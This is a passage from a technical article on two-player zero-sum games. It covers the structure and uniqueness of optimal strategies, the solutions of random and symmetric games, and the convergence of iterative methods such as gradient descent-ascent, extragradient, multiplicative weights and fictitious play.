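| **Row 1** | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| **Row 3** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Row 4** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The maximiser can play optimally by choosing rows 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each, or rows 3 and 4 with probability 1/2 each. The minimiser can play optimally by choosing columns 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each. Shapley's test then has three stages.

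1. **Sort the actions.** All four rows are essential. Against rows 3 and 4 played equally, column 4 costs 2, so it is inadmissible. Column 3 is still undecided, but a search finds that playing columns 2 and 3 with probabilities ¾ and ¼ is optimal, so column 3 is essential.
2. **Check the dimensions.** Column 1 is the average of columns 2 and 3, so the essential part has rank 2. X* therefore has dimension 3 − 2 = 1, and the two strategies already found are its ends. Y* has dimension 4 − 2 = 2, so it is a polygon and must have more vertices.
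3. **Check the edges.** Y* can end only where the probability of an essential row reaches zero or where the cost of an inadmissible column falls to v.

Further searching finds two more vertices, C and D.

| Vertex of Y* | Probabilities of rows 1 to 4 | Cost of column 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 3/2 |
| B | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 2 |
| C | 0, ¼, ¾, 0 | 3 |
| D | 1/10, 0, 3/10, 3/5 | 3/2 |

Row 4 is unused along AC, row 1 along CB and row 2 along BD, while the expected payoff against column 4 is exactly 3/2 along DA. These four edges form a closed quadrilateral, so the list is complete. Segment AB meets neither condition and is a diagonal.

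The two solution sets can be any polytopes of mixed strategies that satisfy the relation between their dimensions. Given two such polytopes, Shapley and his co-authors construct a game with exactly those solutions and any desired value. Each side of a polytope where no probability reaches zero requires one inadmissible action for the opponent. In the game with rows (1, 2, 4) and (4, 2, 1), columns 1 and 3 are the inadmissible actions, and each sets one end of the interval from ⅓ to ⅔.

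### Most games have a unique solution

If both players' solutions are unique, both dimensions are zero, so the players use the same number of actions. Shapley and colleagues proved that tables with a unique solution form an *open* and *dense* set among all tables of a given size. Open means that a table with a unique solution still has one after any small enough change to its entries. Dense means that an arbitrarily small change to the entries of a table with several solutions can produce a table with only one.

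Suppose we change the middle entry of the top row from 2 to 2 + ε, so the rows are (1, 2 + ε, 4) and (4, 2, 1). The expected payoff in column 2 becomes 2 + εq, so its line is no longer flat. For small positive ε, the minimum of the three lines is highest at q = 2/(3 + ε), just below ⅔. For small negative ε, it is highest at q = 1/(3 − ε), just below ⅓. The maximiser's optimal q therefore jumps by about ⅓ when ε changes sign, while the value of the game changes by less than |ε|.

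For this reason, payoffs estimated from data will usually give a unique solution, but it may be a poor guide to the true game. If the true payoffs are nearly tied, a slightly different sample could give very different probabilities.

Uniqueness for one player alone is less stable. In the game with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), the minimiser's only optimal strategy is the left column. If the top row becomes (ε, ε) for small positive ε, the value rises to ε, and the minimiser can play the right column with any probability up to ε and still be optimal.

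### Symmetric games

In a symmetric game, exchanging the players' roles reverses every payment, so A = −Aᵀ and the value is 0. The players also have the same optimal strategies. A mixture z is optimal for the minimiser when Az ≤ 0. Since A = −Aᵀ, transposing this gives zᵀA ≥ 0, the condition for z to be optimal for the maximiser.

If the optimal strategy is unique, it uses an odd number of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, it uses all three, with probability ⅓ each when the stakes are equal, and with probabilities ½, 1/6 and ⅓ under the unequal stakes of the earlier example.

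Brandl proves this using determinants. Transposing a matrix leaves its determinant unchanged, and negating every entry of a matrix of odd size negates its determinant. So if A = −Aᵀ and A has odd size, its determinant equals its own negative and must be zero.

Suppose the unique optimal strategy z uses an even number of actions. If we remove one of them, action i, the payoffs among the others form a matrix of odd size with determinant zero. We can therefore change the probabilities of these other actions by some nonzero list w without changing the payoffs among them. Adding a small multiple of w to z may change the payoff of action i, but we can choose the sign of w so that this payoff does not rise above zero. The payoffs of actions outside the support were strictly below zero, so they stay below zero when the multiple is small enough. After rescaling, the result is a different optimal strategy,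 which contradicts uniqueness.

In matching pennies, each player has a unique optimal strategy, which uses two actions. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, Shapley counts this game as symmetric in a broader sense, because the players' positions become identical if one of them swaps the names of heads and tails. But its matrix does not satisfy A = −Aᵀ, so the argument about determinants does not apply.

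A *tournament game* is a symmetric game in which every payment between two different actions is 1 or −1, so one of any two actions beats the other. According to Brandl, David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan proved in 1992 that every such game has a unique solution. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton extended the result in 1997 to games in which these payments are any odd integers. The extended result also has a short proof using determinants. If a symmetric game has several solutions, then some even-sized block, with the same actions in its rows and columns, has determinant zero. But here such a block has zeros on the diagonal and odd integers elsewhere, so its determinant is odd and cannot be zero.

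Symmetric games can be used to choose between options when we only know how people compare them in pairs. In an election, suppose each player picks a candidate, and the payoff is the number of voters who prefer the maximiser's candidate minus the number who prefer the minimiser's. Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 proposed drawing the winner at random with the probabilities of an optimal strategy, a rule known as *maximal lotteries*. A candidate who beats every other in pairwise votes wins for certain. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the game is rock-paper-scissors and each candidate has a one-in-three chance. With an odd number of voters and no tied rankings, all the margins are odd, so the lottery is unique. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a similar rule for training language models, called *Nash learning from human feedback*.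 The players are two versions of the model, and the payoff is the probability that people prefer one version's answer to the other's. Training aims for a model whose answers no other model would beat more than half the time.

### What typical solutions look like

To see what solutions usually look like, fill a table with m rows and n columns with independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution. A given cell is a saddle point if the other n − 1 entries in its row are all larger and the other m − 1 in its column are all smaller. Of the (m + n − 1)! equally likely orderings of these entries, (m − 1)!(n − 1)! satisfy this. No two entries are equal, so at most one cell is a saddle point, and adding up the chances for all mn cells gives

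probability of a pure saddle point = m! n! / (m + n − 1)!.

The probability that a table of random payoffs has a saddle point in pure strategies is ⅔ for a two-by-two table, 3/10 for a three-by-three table, and about 1 in 9,200 for a ten-by-ten table, so in large random games the players almost always have to mix strategies.

If the distribution is also symmetric around zero, the probability that the game favours the maximiser equals the probability of getting fewer than m heads in m + n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This is ½ when there are equal numbers of rows and columns, and about 91 per cent with ten rows and five columns. The value is positive exactly when some mixture of rows has a positive expected payoff against every column. The question then becomes whether a random m-dimensional subspace of an (m + n)-dimensional space contains a vector with no negative coordinates. *From Bocce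 to Positivity* (Morrison, 2013) connects this to the chance that all the balls in the lawn game bocce land on one side of the target ball.

The value of a large random n × n game is usually very close to zero. In *The Value of a Random Game*, Faris and Maier conjectured from simulations in 1987 that its standard deviation is proportional to 1/n. Cosson and Massoulié proved in January 2026 that it is of this order when the entries are independent standard normal numbers. The lower bound has a short proof. The average of all n² entries has a standard deviation of 1/n and is independent of the differences between the entries. Raising every entry by the same amount raises the value by that amount, so the value varies at least as much as the average does.

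For the other half, the best earlier bound was of order 1/√n, from Jonasson's *On the Optimal Strategy in a Random Game* (2004). Cosson and Massoulié improved it with Gordon's inequality, which compares the random game to a simpler min-max problem in which two independent lists of n random numbers replace the table's n² entries.

Faris and Maier called the benefit of optimal play the "advantage of rationality" over randomness. In a 100-by-100 game, a minimiser who plays every column with equal probability can guarantee an expected payment of at most about 0.25, while the value is typically of order 0.01. Cosson and Massoulié found that if the maximiser has λ√n more actions than the minimiser's n, the expected value is of order λ/n. For n = 100, ten extra actions shift the value by about as much as it varies by chance. Their proof does not produce a strategy that comes this close to the optimum,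 and they ask whether one can be computed more simply than by solving a linear program.

Jonasson proved that, with probability one, a random square game of this kind has a unique solution and both players use the same number of actions. Faris and Maier's simulations suggested that this number is distributed almost like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, so that about half the actions go unused. In *Confirmation in Experimental Mathematics*, they note that Kuhn and Quandt had reached a similar conjecture from experiments in 1963.

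To see why the fraction is about half, let x′ be the minimiser's optimal strategy in the game with one row removed. In the full game, the maximiser uses that row exactly when its payoff against x′ exceeds the value of the smaller game. This payoff is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its standard deviation is at least 1/√n. The smaller game's value is usually much closer to zero than that, so the row is used about half the time. Jonasson used this argument to prove that the average number of actions in use, divided by n, approaches ½.

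He also proved that the number lies between 0.1n and 0.9n with probability approaching 1. A particular k-by-k block contains the solution only if two unlikely events both happen.

- The equations for the block must give probabilities that are all positive. For either player, every pattern of signs in the solution of the equations is equally likely, and only two of the 2^k patterns work. The chance is therefore at most 1/2^(k−1).
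- The actions outside the block must do no better. If the block's value is positive, all n − k of the minimiser's other columns must cost more than a positive number, and each does so with a probability below ½. If it is negative, the same holds for the maximiser's other rows. The chance is at most 1/2^(n−k).

Multiplying these gives a probability of at most 1/2^(n−1) for each block, whatever its size. There are too few small or large blocks for their combined probability to be high. In a 100-by-100 game, the probability that each player uses exactly ten actions is below 1 in 2,000.

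*Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (2026) adds that, in the limit of large games, random fluctuations in the number of actions used are independent of the value.

Brandl found the exact distribution of the support for random symmetric games. In a game with n actions, each of the 2^(n−1) sets with an odd number of actions is the support with probability 1/2^(n−1), and sets with an even number have probability zero. The proof multiplies the same two kinds of probability as Jonasson's, but here both are exact. The result requires that the solution be unique with probability one, and that reversing the sign of every payment between any group of actions and the rest leave the distribution of games unchanged. Independent normal payments satisfy both conditions, as does a random tournament game.

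With three actions, for example, each single action has probability ¼ of being the whole solution, and so does the mixture of all three. We can check this by counting tournament games. Of the eight ways to decide three pairwise contests, two form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, and each action beats both of the others in two of the remaining six.

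## Finding saddle points by repeated updates

A linear program solves any matrix game exactly, but it is often too slow for very large games, as Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) note in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*. It also does not handle smooth payoffs in general. The alternative is to start from a guess and improve it step by step, using only payoffs or slopes at the pairs visited so far. The most obvious method of this kind fails on the game xy, and most of the others modify it to fix this failure.

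### Gradient descent-ascent

In *gradient descent-ascent*, the minimiser steps down the slope of f while the maximiser steps up it. If z_t = (x_t, y_t) is the pair after t steps, F is the game vector field and η is the *step size*, the update is

z_{t+1} = z_t − ηF(z_t).

If the strategies have to stay in a convex set, each player then moves to the nearest allowed point, a step called *projection*.

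For f = xy with no limits on x and y, F is (y, −x), so one step leads from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The squared distance of the new pair from the solution (0, 0) is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), and 100 steps at η = 0.1 increase it by about 64 per cent. A step follows the tangent to a circle around the origin, so it ends outside that circle.

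As the step size shrinks to zero, the path approaches a curve on which x changes at rate −y and y at rate x. The rate of change of x² + y² is then −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the curve is a circle. Smaller steps follow this circle more closely but never move inwards. For example, 1,000 steps at η = 0.01 cover the same stretch of the path as 100 steps at η = 0.1 and increase the distance from the origin by 5 per cent.

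Giving the players different positive step sizes does not help. Shugart and Altschuler (2025) point out in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that with step sizes α and β, the update on xy multiplies areas by 1 + αβ, so it cannot shrink a region of starting points to the origin. Gradient descent-ascent with the usual step sizes fails on every unconstrained bilinear game. If x and y have to lie between −1 and 1, the players spiral outwards until the edges of the square stop them, and then keep circling.

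Curvature can offset the outward drift. For f(x, y) = (μ/2)x² + bxy − (μ/2)y² with μ > 0, one step gives

x_{t+1} = (1 − ημ)x_t − ηby_t

y_{t+1} = (1 − ημ)y_t + ηbx_t,

which multiplies the squared distance from the origin by

(1 − ημ)² + η²b² = 1 − 2ημ + η²(μ² + b²).

This is less than 1 exactly when

η < 2μ/(μ² + b²).

The best step size is half this limit. If μ = 0.1 and b = 1, the step size must be below 0.198, and even the best one takes 463 steps to bring the players ten times closer to the solution. If b were 0, any step size below 20 would work, and a step size of 10 would reach the solution in one step.

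### Recognising cycling

When the payment is xy and η = 0.1, the players take about 63 steps to go around the origin once. The payment passes through 0, the value of the game, four times on the way, so a user who checks the payment at one of those moments might think the game is solved.

The duality gap of the current pair is a better measure to track, as is the length of F if there are no constraints. If this measure levels off or grows while the strategies keep returning to similar places, the players are probably cycling. If they are, the gap of the running average of the strategies should fall even though the gap of the current pair does not, and halving the step size should roughly double the number of steps per lap without making the laps much smaller. If halving the step size makes the players spiral inwards instead, the original step was too large.

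### Averaging

The average of the pairs visited can approach the solution even when the pairs themselves do not. On xy we can calculate it exactly. Since x_{t+1} − x_t = −ηy_t, adding up T steps gives

average of y = (x_0 − x_T)/(ηT),

and similarly the average of x is (y_T − y_0)/(ηT). Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the players are at a distance of 1.64 from the solution after 100 steps, but their average is at a distance of only 0.26. If η stays fixed, however, the average eventually diverges too, because the distance of z_T from the origin grows exponentially. With η = 1/√T it grows by a factor of at most √e, about 1.65, and the average ends within 2.65/√T of the solution.

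Averaging works for every convex-concave payoff on bounded sets if F is bounded. Let G be the greatest length of F, and D the greatest distance from the starting pair to any allowed pair. For any allowed pair z′ = (x′, y′), the update gives

|z_{t+1} − z′|² ≤ |z_t − z′|² − 2ηF(z_t) · (z_t − z′) + η²G².

A projection can only make the left side smaller. When we add these inequalities over T steps, most of the distances cancel, leaving

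average of F(z_t) · (z_t − z′) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

Each term on the left is at least f(x_t, y′) − f(x′, y_t), by the tangent argument used earlier to bound the gap. Since f is convex in x and concave in y, this difference at the average strategies is at most its average over the steps. So the gap of the average pair is at most the right-hand side, which is DG/√T for the best step size, η = D/(G√T). Halving this bound takes four times as many steps.

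The argument gives no bound on the gap of the last pair, z_T. The last pair matters to anyone who wants to know how players behave, because it reflects their day-to-day play (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*). It also matters in games between neural networks, where averaging the parameters of several networks may produce a useless one. Researchers therefore distinguish *average-iterate* guarantees from *last-iterate* guarantees. A *best-iterate* guarantee, which ensures that at least one of the pairs visited is good, lies between them.

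### Taking turns

In alternating gradient descent-ascent, the maximiser responds to the minimiser's new position instead of the old one. On xy this gives

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηy_t, y_{t+1} = y_t + ηx_{t+1}.

Substituting these formulas shows that the quantity

x² + y² − ηxy

is the same after every step. For η below 2 its level curves are ellipses, so the players neither diverge nor converge. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, their distance from the solution always stays between 0.97 and 1.03.

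Because the pairs stay bounded with alternating moves, their average approaches the solution at rate 1/T with a fixed step size, compared with 1/√T for simultaneous moves. James Bailey, Gauthier Gidel and Georgios Piliouras proved this in 2020 for games without constraints. Nan, Das Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent–Ascent in Bilinear Games*, take up the constrained case, which had remained open. For a fixed number of steps, they solve a semidefinite program to search for the game on which the method does worst. They consider a 1/T rate surprising for such a simple change because it usually requires a more complex method.

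### Looking one step ahead

The *extragradient* method, which Galina Korpelevich introduced in 1976, makes the last iterate converge. It takes a trial step to a look-ahead point h_t, measures the slopes there, and uses them for the real step from z_t:

h_t = z_t − ηF(z_t)

z_{t+1} = z_t − ηF(h_t).

On xy, the look-ahead point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), and the real step leads to

((1 − η²)x − ηy, (1 − η²)y + ηx).

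The squared distance is multiplied by (1 − η²)² + η², so the distance itself changes by the factor

√(1 − η² + η⁴),

which is less than 1 for every η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.1, 100 steps reduce the distance by 39 per cent. At the best step size, η = 1/√2, each step reduces it by 13 per cent. In the example with μ = 0.1 and b = 1, where gradient descent-ascent took 463 steps to bring the players ten times closer, extragradient with η = 0.5 takes 13. Each of its steps requires two gradients, so this is 26 gradients against 463.

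For general payoffs, the safe step size depends on how fast F can change. Suppose F is *L-Lipschitz*, which means that |F(z) − F(w)| ≤ L|z − w| for all z and w. For xy, L is 1, and for the matrix payoff yᵀAx it is the largest singular value of A. Expanding the squared distance gives, for any allowed z′,

|z_{t+1} − z′|² ≤ |z_t − z′|² − 2ηF(h_t) · (h_t − z′) − (1 − η²L²)|z_t − h_t|².

If η is at most 1/L, the last term is never positive. When z′ is a solution and f is convex-concave, the middle term is not positive either, so no step moves the players further from any solution. Summing the inequality over the T steps for arbitrary z′, as before, shows that the average of the look-ahead points has a gap of at most D²/(2ηT). This bound shrinks as 1/T, whereas the bound for averaged plain gradient descent-ascent shrinks as 1/√T.

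*Optimistic* gradient descent-ascent saves the extra gradient by reusing the previous one:

z_{t+1} = z_t − η(2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1})).

The bracket equals F(z_t) plus its latest change, so it is an estimate of the next gradient. On xy with η = 0.1, 100 steps reduce the distance to the saddle point by about 39 per cent. Extragradient achieves the same reduction in 100 steps but needs twice as many gradient evaluations.

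Leonid Popov proposed this method in 1980 and proved that its last iterate converges to a saddle point for any smooth convex-concave payoff if η is below 1/(3L). Orabona (2026) notes in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* that few people knew of Popov's result, so later authors proved weaker ones. Like extragradient, Popov's version has a separate look-ahead point h_t, but it calculates this point from the previous gradient.

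1. For any solution z*, the quantity |z_t − z*|² + ηL|z_t − h_{t−1}|² never increases, and each step lowers it by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distances moved. It cannot fall below zero, so the distances moved shrink to zero.
2. The pairs stay in a bounded region, so some of them come arbitrarily close to a point z̄. A step starting from z̄ would not move, which means that z̄ is a saddle point.
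3. Taking z* to be z̄, the quantity in part 1 gets arbitrarily close to zero and never rises again. The whole sequence therefore converges to z̄.

The method thus settles on a single saddle point even when the game has many.

### Anchoring

Instead of looking ahead, the players can be held back by a pull towards their starting point. Ernest Ryu, Kun Yuan and Wotao Yin proposed this *anchored* version of gradient descent-ascent in 2019:

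z_{t+1} = z_t − α_tF(z_t) + β_t(z_0 − z_t).

Both the step size α_t and the pull β_t shrink over time. Ryu and his co-authors proved that |F(z_t)|² falls almost as fast as 1/t, but could not show that it reaches that rate. In April 2026 Surina, Suggala and colleagues, in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, settled the question. An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof autonomously and wrote it in the proof language Lean. It uses the schedule

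α_t = 1/(L√(t + γ)), β_t = γ/(t + γ), with γ ≥ 2.

The proof first shows that the players never get more than √12 times as far from a solution as they were at the start, and then that the distance between consecutive pairs is at most a constant divided by t + γ. Rearranging the update gives

F(z_t) = (z_t − z_{t+1})/α_t + (β_t/α_t)(z_0 − z_t).

Both terms on the right are of order 1/√t, so |F(z_t)|² is of order 1/t.

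In the same month, Cai and Zheng, in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, extended the result to games with constraints by adding a projection to each step. F need not be zero at a saddle point on the boundary of the constraint set, so they measure the minimum length of the sum of F and a vector normal to the set. The table draws on their comparison and gives last-iterate rates for smooth convex-concave payoffs. The last column refers to the length of F, or to this minimum length when there are constraints.

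| Method | Gradients per step | Gap of the average | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 1 | 1/√T on bounded sets | Can diverge |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1/T | 1/√T |
| Optimistic | 1 | 1/T | 1/√T |
| Anchored | 1 | – | 1/√T |
| Extragradient with anchoring | 2 | – | 1/T |

TaeHo Yoon and Ryu proved in 2021 that no method of this kind can improve on 1/T for the last iterate, so combining a look-ahead step with an anchor is optimal up to a constant factor. Some papers state rates for the squared length of F, which turns 1/√T into 1/T and 1/T into 1/T², so Surina and colleagues' rate of 1/t is the same as Cai and Zheng's rate of 1/√T.

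### Steps in the wrong direction

Shugart and Altschuler showed that gradient descent-ascent can converge without any extra terms if some of its step sizes are negative. On xy, suppose the minimiser first steps forwards and the maximiser backwards, each with step size h:

(x, y) → (x − hy, y − hx).

In the next step the minimiser goes backwards and the maximiser forwards, so each adds h times the other's current position. The minimiser ends at

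x − hy + h(y − hx) = (1 − h²)x,

and the maximiser at (1 − h²)y. The movements of order h cancel, and what remains points straight at the solution. With h = 1, the players reach it in two steps.

A larger bilinear game generally has several singular values, and no single h works for all of them. Shugart and Altschuler vary h from pair to pair and obtain the best rate any first-order method can achieve. They also prove that the method fails on bilinear games unless the step sizes are sometimes negative, differ between the players and change over time.

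The same schedule fails when the gradient is not linear. For general convex-concave payoffs, Shugart and Altschuler use a schedule in which only one player, chosen at random, moves in every second step. Their guarantee applies to the best iterate, and the rate matches those of the extragradient and optimistic methods.

Methods that treat the two players differently have a small advantage over methods that apply the same update to x and y. In *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities*, Shugart and Altschuler compared the two kinds on quadratic payoffs. The best asymmetric method is faster by a factor of about 2.6 in the convex-concave case and about 1.3 in the strongly convex-concave case.

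*Momentum* adds a multiple of the previous movement to each step, which speeds up ordinary minimisation. On xy it makes simultaneous gradient descent-ascent diverge for every positive multiple. A negative multiple dampens the rotation instead, and it works if the players take turns:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η(gradient of f in x at (x_t, y_t)) − ½(x_t − x_{t−1})

y_{t+1} = y_t + η(gradient of f in y at (x_{t+1}, y_t)) − ½(y_t − y_{t−1}).

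*Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) gave the first proof that negative momentum converges for all smooth convex-concave payoffs. With η = 1/(5L), the average of |F(z_t)|² over T steps is at most 300L²/T times the squared initial distance from a solution. Because this bounds an average, it guarantees a small |F(z_t)|² for a typical pair but not for the last one.

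If the payoff also curves by at least μ in each player's variable, the last iterate converges, and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to L/μ. Extragradient and optimistic methods achieve the same rate. Earlier work had shown that negative momentum with simultaneous moves needs at least on the order of (L/μ)^1.5 steps, so taking turns reduces the number of steps needed.

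### Multiplicative weights

In a matrix game, projecting onto the set of mixed strategies can be avoided by multiplying probabilities instead of adding to them. The *multiplicative weights* method updates each column and row by

new x_j proportional to x_j · exp(−η(yᵀA)_j)

new y_i proportional to y_i · exp(η(Ax)_i),

and then rescales each list to add up to 1. Actions that do well against the opponent's current mixture become more likely, and no probability ever reaches zero. The averages converge, but if the game has a fully mixed solution, the current strategies drift towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. The optimistic version replaces each payoff with twice the latest payoff minus the one before.

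In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) studied the last iterate of this version in games with a unique solution that uses every action. The distance from the solution eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, but the number of steps needed grows exponentially in 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the solution. They proved that this dependence is unavoidable. Even a large proportional change barely moves a probability that is close to zero. Multiplying 0.001 by 1.2 adds only 0.0002, so a player who gives an action almost no probability may need many steps to correct a mistake.

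In 2024, Yang Cai and co-authors showed that for any number of steps T, there is a two-by-two game in which the gap is still above a fixed constant after T steps. No single rate can therefore cover all games, even those with two actions per player. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that in two-by-two games, the best of the first T pairs has a gap of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, though its probabilities may still be far from the solution's.

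Until June 2026, no one knew whether the last iterate always converges. Orabona proved that it does, for every smooth convex-concave payoff on two sets of mixed strategies and every η below 1/(3L), whether or not the solution is unique. The theorem gives no convergence rate. Part 2 of Popov's proof does not work here, because multiplicative weights can slow down near the boundary without being near a solution. Orabona filled this gap by showing that any action whose probability goes to zero does no better than the actions still in use, which is half of the support test. He found this argument with help from ChatGPT.

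### Fictitious play

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced around 1950, uses best replies instead of slopes. In each round, each player chooses a pure action that is a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. The proposed solution is the pair of frequencies, so the method needs no separate averaging step.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the duality gap of these frequencies tends to zero in every matrix game. Her proof uses induction on the size of the matrix. Each row's score is its total payoff against the columns played so far, and each column's score is its total loss against the rows played so far. After t rounds, the largest row score minus the smallest column score is t times the duality gap. The proof divides the rounds into blocks of some long fixed length s and uses a to denote the largest absolute value of any matrix entry.

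If some action is never a best reply during a block, play in that block is the same as in a smaller game without that action. By the induction assumption, the difference in scores then grows by at most εs, and we can make ε as small as we like by choosing s large enough. If every action is a best reply at some point in the block, every row ends the block within 2as of the best row, because two scores can move apart by at most 2a per round. The same holds for columns. A weighted average of the row scores equals a weighted average of the column scores, so the difference is then at most 4as. Counting from the last block in which every action was a best reply at some point, the difference after t rounds is at most about 4as + εt. Dividing by t gives a gap that eventually falls below cε for any c > 1.

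The argument gives a very weak rate. Harold Shapiro showed in 1958 that, for a game with m rows and n columns, it implies a gap of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds. In a ten-by-ten game this is t^(−1/18), so halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every game.

Rock-paper-scissors shows where this rate comes from. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes what happens when both players break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. Each run is two rounds longer than the one before, so n runs take n² rounds, while the best score grows in proportion to n. After nine rounds the frequencies are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the gap is 4/9. At the end of every third run the gap is 4/(3√t),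 so after 900 rounds it is 4/90.

Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found the first counterexample to Karlin's conjecture in 2014. In the game whose matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with n actions per player, the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n), but only if an adversary breaks ties between best replies in whichever way slows progress most. Jacob Abernethy, Kevin Lai and Andre Wibisono showed in 2021 that the rate in this game is t^(−1/2) if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of priority, so the conjecture could still have been true when ties were not broken adversarially.

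Wang disproved this weaker version with a ten-by-ten game that has no ties after the first round. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth is played only in the first round, to set the initial scores. Play stays within one copy, then moves to the next. Because of the payoffs between copies, each copy resumes as if its earlier progress had been partly undone. The kth visit to a copy lasts on the order of k² rounds, so k visits take on the order of k³. The best score is then of order k², and dividing it by the number of rounds, t, gives a gap of order t^(−1/3).

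In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the rate can be slower still. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap is of order t^(−1/k). As before, there are no ties after a prescribed first action. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly enlarges the game. Each enlargement adds actions that let play follow a long stretch of the smaller game and then reset the relative scores so that a similar stretch can begin. They developed the construction with ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof has been checked in Lean.

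No fixed power of t therefore bounds the gap in all matrix games. With 76 actions per player, for example, the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/8), and at that rate reducing it tenfold takes a hundred million times as many rounds. Researchers do not yet know how slow fictitious play can be for a given number of actions when ties are not broken adversarially, or which games satisfy Karlin's rate.

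Robinson's theorem also does not guarantee that the frequencies converge when there are several solutions. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in some games they never do, however the players break ties. One such game is the earlier one with rows (1, 2, 4) and (4, 2, 1), where the maximiser's optimal probabilities for row 1 run from ⅓ to ⅔. While the maximiser's frequency of row 1 is inside this interval, the minimiser plays column 2, which gives both rows the same payoff. The row with the higher score when the frequency enters the interval therefore stays ahead, and the maximiser keeps playing it until the frequency leaves at the other end. The minimiser then switches to a column that favours the other row, and eventually the frequency swings back. The swings take longer and longer but do not get smaller.

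Changing the weights can speed up fictitious play. The standard version gives the new best reply a weight of 1/(t + 1), whatever its effect on the gap. Markakis and Santorinaios instead choose the weight that minimizes the gap. This can get stuck in rock-paper-scissors. If both players start with rock and move to ⅓ rock and ⅔ paper, paper and scissors are tied as best replies, and adding more paper does not reduce the gap. They require a small minimum weight to get past such ties, and the gap then falls at rate 1/T, with a constant that depends on the game. Christopher Harris proved a 1/T rate for a continuous-time version of fictitious play in 1998.

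### Noisy gradients

Often the players can only estimate the gradient, for example from a random sample of data. The gap of the average is still of order 1/√T when the noise has mean zero and bounded variance. But Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, point out that the last iterates of the extragradient and optimistic methods may not converge, even on bilinear games.

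On xy we can see why. Suppose each gradient in the extragradient method has independent noise with mean zero and expected squared length σ². Adding the noise to the two steps gives

expected |z_{t+1}|² = (1 − η² + η⁴) · expected |z_t|² + (η² + η⁴)σ².

Each step reduces the squared distance to the saddle point by a fraction of about η², while the noise adds about η²σ². These effects balance when the squared distance is about σ², whatever the step size, so smaller steps only make the players take longer to reach that distance.

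Zheng and colleagues solve this problem by adding curvature. They replace f with

f(x, y) + (τ/2)|x|² − (τ/2)|y|²

for a small τ > 0. On xy, the method now removes a fraction of about 2ητ at each step. The squared distance settles near ησ²/(2τ), which does shrink with η. In general, the added terms also shift the solution, so a larger τ makes the method more stable but less accurate. When the number of steps is known in advance, the best balance gives the last iterate a gap of order T^(−1/4). The players can also reduce τ and η gradually if they do not know when they will stop, and the rate is then T^(−1/5) with constraints.

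Maiti and colleagues study players with even less information, who observe only their own payoffs and know nothing about the opponent's choices. In each phase of their method, both players stay close to the running average of the strategies that an optimistic method has proposed, with small random deviations to estimate the slopes. Because the players follow this average, the last iterate converges when the average does. For bilinear payoffs on bounded convex sets, the gap falls at a rate of T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

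### Choosing a method

A linear programming solver is the simplest choice for matrix games it can handle. For larger ones, optimistic gradient steps with projection are a good default. Maiti and colleagues cite a result by Chen-Yu Wei and co-authors that, in a bilinear game on polytopes, the distance from the last iterate of such optimistic methods to the set of solutions shrinks by a constant factor per step. Optimistic multiplicative weights avoids the projection but may stall if the solution gives some action a very small probability. Fictitious play is useful mainly when one can compute only best replies, as in some very large games. In every case, the user can calculate the exact gap from the row and column payoffs and stop when it is small enough.

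For a smooth convex-concave game, the extragradient and optimistic methods need only a step size small compared with 1/L. The optimistic method takes less computation per step. If L is unknown, one can start with a guess and reduce the step size whenever the length of F keeps growing. Adding an anchor to extragradient is worthwhile when the payoff has little curvature and the last pair must be accurate.

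With noisy gradients, the average of the iterates has the best guarantee, so it is the natural output whenever averaging strategies makes sense. If the last pair must be used instead, adding curvature makes it converge, but more slowly. At the rates above, reducing the gap tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps for the last pair, compared with 100 times as many for the average.

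## What changes when the payoff is not convex-concave

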